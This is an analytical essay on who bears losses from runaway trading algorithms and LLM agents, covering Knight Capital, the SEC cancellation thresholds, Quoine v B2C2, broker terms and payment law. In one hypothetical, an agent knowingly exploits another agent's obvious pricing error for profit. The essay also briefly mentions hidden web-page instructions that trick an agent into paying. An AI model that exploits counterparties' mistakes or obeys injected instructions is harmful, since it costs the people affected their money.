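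### Why Goldman got relief and Knight did not

Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades its router had made on 1 August 2012, but the SEC held to its rules, according to press reporting cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports. Shares of Wizzard Software, a tiny company among those affected, had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76. Knight's shareholders lost 70 percent of their equity, and a group of firms led by Jefferies had to rescue it, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

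A year later, cancellations and price changes cut Goldman's possible loss from $500 million to about $38 million, according to SEC Actions. That reduction of about $462 million was almost exactly what Knight had lost. On the New York Stock Exchange's two options markets, about 80 percent of the erroneous contracts were cancelled, a source told Reuters. Two days after Goldman's error, Themis Trading's *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013) pointed out that both firms were brokers and market makers with a runaway algorithm.

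Shares and options have separate cancellation rules, but both depend mainly on how wrong the price was, which probably explains most of the difference between Goldman's case and Knight's. Goldman's $1 offers were often far from the market price, while Knight made most of its trades fairly close to it. Knight's loss was enormous because it traded so many shares, and the rules for shares don't allow a firm to cancel trades because it bought too much at a nearly normal price.

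### Clearer thresholds after the flash crash

After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier level. Their rules set minimum distances of 3 to 10 percent but let them choose a higher figure, and they chose 60 percent after the event. For a stock worth $40, an investor who had sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while one who had sold at $16.10 did not. The SEC (2010) concluded that this process had added to the day's confusion. In September it approved rules that fixed the thresholds in advance for most large events:

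| Situation | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far from the reference price |
|---|---:|
| Trading pause in a stock priced at $25 or less | 10% |
| Trading pause in a stock priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| Trading pause in a stock priced above $50 | 3% |
| No pause, 5 to 19 stocks affected | 10% |
| No pause, 20 or more stocks affected | 30% |

The reference price was the price that triggered the pause or, if there was no pause, usually the price of the last normal trade. Knight's malfunction affected 154 stocks and began at the opening, when single-stock pauses did not yet apply, so the 30 percent threshold probably applied. Prices moved by more than ten percent in 37 stocks that morning, but trades were canceled in only six, which is consistent with a 30 percent threshold.

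Under these thresholds, a seller could lose almost 19 percent without any remedy. If a $20 stock fell 10 percent to $18 and triggered a pause, a trade executed before the pause took effect would stand unless its price was another 10 percent lower, at $16.20 or below. Another commenter warned the SEC that someone could deliberately cause an erroneous trade in one more stock to move an event from the 10 percent category to the 30 percent one.

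The Limit Up-Limit Down price bands later made most cancellations unnecessary during regular trading hours. In September 2022 the SEC approved a rule for one of Cboe's exchanges that generally lets trades inside the band stand, and NYSE Arca filed a matching rule, published in the Federal Register. Trades before and after regular hours can still be reviewed because no bands apply then. Trades in warrants, such as UBS's runaway purchases, can also still be reviewed.

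NYSE Arca's filing also covers cases where the price bands are wrong. In one example, a $20 stock pauses at $22 and reopens without an auction, with only a $10 bid and a $90 offer left. The system takes the midpoint, $50, as the new reference price and permits trades between $45 and $55. The exchange can then use $22 as the reference price instead and cancel the trades. An LLM agent that sent a market order then would have a good chance of getting its money back.

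The same agent would get no relief if it bought the wrong company's shares at the market price. The 2010 rules also clarified that the provision for system malfunctions covers the exchange's systems, not a user's.

### What a cancellation does to the other side

Canceling a trade can hurt someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $13 on one exchange during a sudden fall and sells them at $18 on another. The stock returns to $20, and the first exchange cancels the purchase. The trader has sold 1,000 shares without owning any and has to buy them at $20, losing $2,000. If the stock rises to $22 before the trader learns of the cancellation, the loss is $4,000.

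Four commenters on the 2010 rules therefore wanted exchanges to correct the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it. If the exchange changed the purchase price to $18, the trader would give up the windfall but break even. The SEC approved the cancellation rules anyway because it saw them as a first step and did not want to delay them.

SEC chair Mary Schapiro defended the refusal to rescue Knight on different grounds, saying she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from a firm's own technology mistakes. A firm that expects to get its money back has less reason to test its software. Schapiro also said that Knight's loss had led other firms to ask what would happen to them in the same situation, and that the industry had proposed kill switches run by exchanges. Firms evidently still had more to learn, since Goldman made its error only ten months after those remarks.

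The best argument for cancelling mistaken trades is that it protects bystanders. The small investors whose stop orders sold shares for pennies in the flash crash neither caused it nor could have prevented it. But a rule based on price applies equally to them and to the firm whose program went wrong. If trades are cancelled only when the price is off by more than 30 percent, a mistaken buyer still bears overpayments of up to 30 percent on each trade. Almost all of Knight's loss came from trades within the cancellation thresholds, while most of Goldman's came from trades outside them.

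### *Quoine v B2C2*: ether at 250 times its price

Crypto exchanges write their own rules on mistaken trades. The leading case on what happens when those rules fail is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98 percent of the market-making trades on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received an error message because someone had switched off that notification.

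Over the next six days, the order book slowly emptied. On 19 April, Quoine's system used the few remaining orders to value the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether. It wrongly classified them as unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally set its prices from the 20 best orders in the order book. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had realised that the program would fail if the book was empty, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's system sold about 3,000 on its behalf because the system did not check whether the customer had enough.

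Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's user agreement described a filled order as "irreversible". A separate risk statement on its website allowed Quoine to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it. An exchange that wants the power to undo trades therefore has to put it clearly in the contract.

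### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's remaining defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But two programs made these contracts, and neither could know anything in the legal sense.

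Four of the five judges looked instead at what Boonen knew. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges reasoned that a program's offers could be traced to its programmer's decisions. They asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone acting by mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that mistake.

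The trial judge considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the code. The appeal court also considered what he learned afterwards, up to when the contract was made, so a programmer who learns of a fault and leaves the program running cannot claim ignorance.

Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he had chosen it mainly to keep the program running and protect the firm in unusual conditions. He did not learn of Quoine's fault until after the trades. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about whether Quoine's platform would work, not about the price itself. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing them. The trial judge had already declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had since risen sharply, so damages were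 left for a later hearing.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. That was easy to answer, because B2C2 had written to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". In his view, the majority's approach would have let Quoine reverse the trades only if Boonen had foreseen that every trade at his fallback price would be a mistake, which almost no programmer could have done.

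The majority objected that this relied on an imagined human check that both sides had chosen to do without. Traders who use programs accept that contracts will form before anyone has seen them, and they need to know whether those contracts will hold. B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal, so undoing the trades could have left it exposed to losses, like the trader in the example above. Mance answered that a court can refuse to undo a trade if doing so would harm a third party who bought in good faith.

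Mance's test gives the fairer result for a trade at 250 times the market price, but it would be hard to apply to one at 1.3 times. A fixed threshold like those of the US exchanges settles such cases faster, if there is a reliable market price to measure from.

### Offers that nobody wrote in advance

The majority's test fits LLM agents badly. An agent told to "sell my tokens at a good price" chooses the price itself, and may choose a different one if asked again. The user wrote the instruction, an AI company trained the model and the broker supplied the tools, but none of them chose the price. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected that the law would need to develop to deal with a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

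Suppose one customer's agent enters a unit price as the total, offering 100 tokens worth $2 each for $2 in all. Another customer's agent writes in its log that the seller has obviously made an error, and buys them. If a person had bought the tokens knowing of the mistake, the contract would be void. Under the majority's test, the buyer probably keeps them, because no person knew of the error before the sale. Like the spoofing ban, that test would give owners a reason not to read their agents' logs.

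The test would still catch a buyer who asks for such trades. The buyer's prompt is the closest equivalent to Boonen's code, and a prompt such as "Look for sellers who have put the decimal point in the wrong place" is good evidence of a plan to exploit mistakes, even though it names no particular trade.

Mance's test works better for AI agents because it does not depend on finding a programmer. A court would consider whether the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances, whichever program made the offer. The test would also protect an owner whose agent makes an absurd offer, provided the other side still has what it bought. Courts would have to decide case by case what counts as absurd for goods without a market price, such as a hotel room or a second-hand guitar. Courts outside Singapore are free to choose either approach.

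### What brokers' terms and investor insurance leave to the customer

If the trade stands, a customer can try to recover the loss from the broker, but brokers' terms make this difficult. Robinhood states that customers who connect an outside agent "assume all risk" for its orders, and that it is not responsible for losses from the agent's decisions. Finder compared the disclosures of five platforms in August 2026 and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The brokerage Public makes customers responsible for checking an agent's instructions before activating the agent.

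Robinhood offers to compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, and to help resolve disputes. That could produce useful evidence, but the offer isn't a promise to pay. The terms are less clear about faults in Robinhood's own software. If an agent sends one buy order and the broker carries it out twice, the agent didn't decide to make the second purchase. US securities law voids contract terms that waive compliance with its rules, but a broker's breach of the market access rule doesn't automatically entitle a customer to compensation.

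The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It does not cover falls in value or bad advice. If a customer's AI agent loses $5,000 on a foolish trade, SIPC does not cover the loss, because nothing is missing from the account.

### When an agent makes the wrong payment

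The US rules on payment errors are more generous, but they mostly protect people against payments they did not authorise. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, generally limits a customer's loss to $50 if they promptly report a stolen card or password. This protection does not apply to transfers made by someone the customer gave access to, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. The regulation also excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker.

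If courts treat an LLM agent like a person to whom the customer lent a card, its mistaken payments will usually count as authorised because the customer gave it access. This would apply even if it paid $500 instead of $50. A payment caused by a hidden instruction on a web page is harder to classify, because a fraudster caused it but the customer's agent sent it. Regulation E was written for people and does not settle the question. Customers can avoid later losses by telling the bank as soon as they disconnect an agent.

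Credit cards offer somewhat more protection. A cardholder can dispute a charge for the wrong amount or for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If an agent orders the wrong headphones and the shop sends exactly what it ordered, the customer has neither ground for a dispute and has to rely on the shop's return policy.

### Suing the company behind the AI

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known case about a company's own chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

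Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The loss was purely financial, so the decision is directly relevant to agents that handle money. But the tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

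Moffatt v. Air Canada helps people who deal with a company's AI much more than people whose own agent makes a mistake. A customer who sends an agent to negotiate with a shop is in Air Canada's position and may have to honour what the agent agreed to. Robinhood's argument that it does not control the agent would be weaker for its newer in-app agents than for the outside agents that customers connect, because Robinhood supplies the in-app agents, much as Air Canada supplied its chatbot.

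Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law can apply to lost money because it is not limited to physical harm. However, it creates no new right to sue. A claimant still has to show, for example, that the company broke a contract or was negligent, and California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. The company can still argue that it did not cause the loss, could not have foreseen it, or shares the blame with the user.

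The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim without proving that its maker was careless. But the harm must be death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data that they did not use for work. Purely financial loss is not enough, so a customer could have a claim if a defective agent wiped their family photographs, but not if it lost their savings on the stock market. Europeans have to rely on contracts and national law to recover such financial losses. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

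### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person has both the means and a reason to prevent the next one. The present rules follow this principle for some mistakes but not for others:

| Mistake | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply | Who usually pays now |
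|---|---|---|
| A trading firm's program floods the market | The firm | The firm, unless prices were far enough off to cancel |
| An exchange's fault causes absurd trades | The exchange | The exchange in *Quoine*, because it had no valid right to cancel |
| A shop's chatbot misstates a policy | The shop | The shop, if courts follow *Moffatt* |
| A customer tells an agent to gamble | The customer | The customer |
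| An agent misreads a clear instruction | The AI company, or the broker through limits | The customer |
| A hidden instruction tricks an agent into paying | The AI company or the payment provider | Unsettled, but often the customer |

The mismatch in the fifth row matters because one company can fix a fault for everyone. Suppose a broker has 150,000 agent accounts, and each year one account in a thousand loses $5,000 because the agent confuses shares with dollars. The losses total $750,000 a year. The broker could check each order against the customer's instruction for $300,000 a year, or $2 per account, which no customer could do alone at that price. The check is clearly worth having, but a broker that pays none of the loss saves nothing directly by adding it.

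If the broker had to pay half of these losses, it would save $375,000 by spending $300,000. Customers would still bear the other half, so they would have a reason to write careful instructions. Full compensation would give the broker a stronger incentive, but some customers might then take wild risks and blame the agent when they lost. The rule could limit this abuse by covering only trades that contradict a recorded instruction or exceed a limit the customer had set. Such a rule would rarely help customers who told their agent only to make money, since almost any losing trade fits that instruction.

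A similar compromise was possible in *Quoine*. The ruling made the exchange pay for its neglected alert and missing balance check, but it also gave B2C2 a claim to a windfall of about 3,080 bitcoin. Mance's approach would have removed the windfall, but also much of Quoine's reason to be careful. The compromise would have let the exchange reverse absurd trades but made it compensate the other side for any loss the reversal caused. Quoine would have kept some incentive to be careful, and B2C2 would have recovered any loss on the bitcoin it had already resold.
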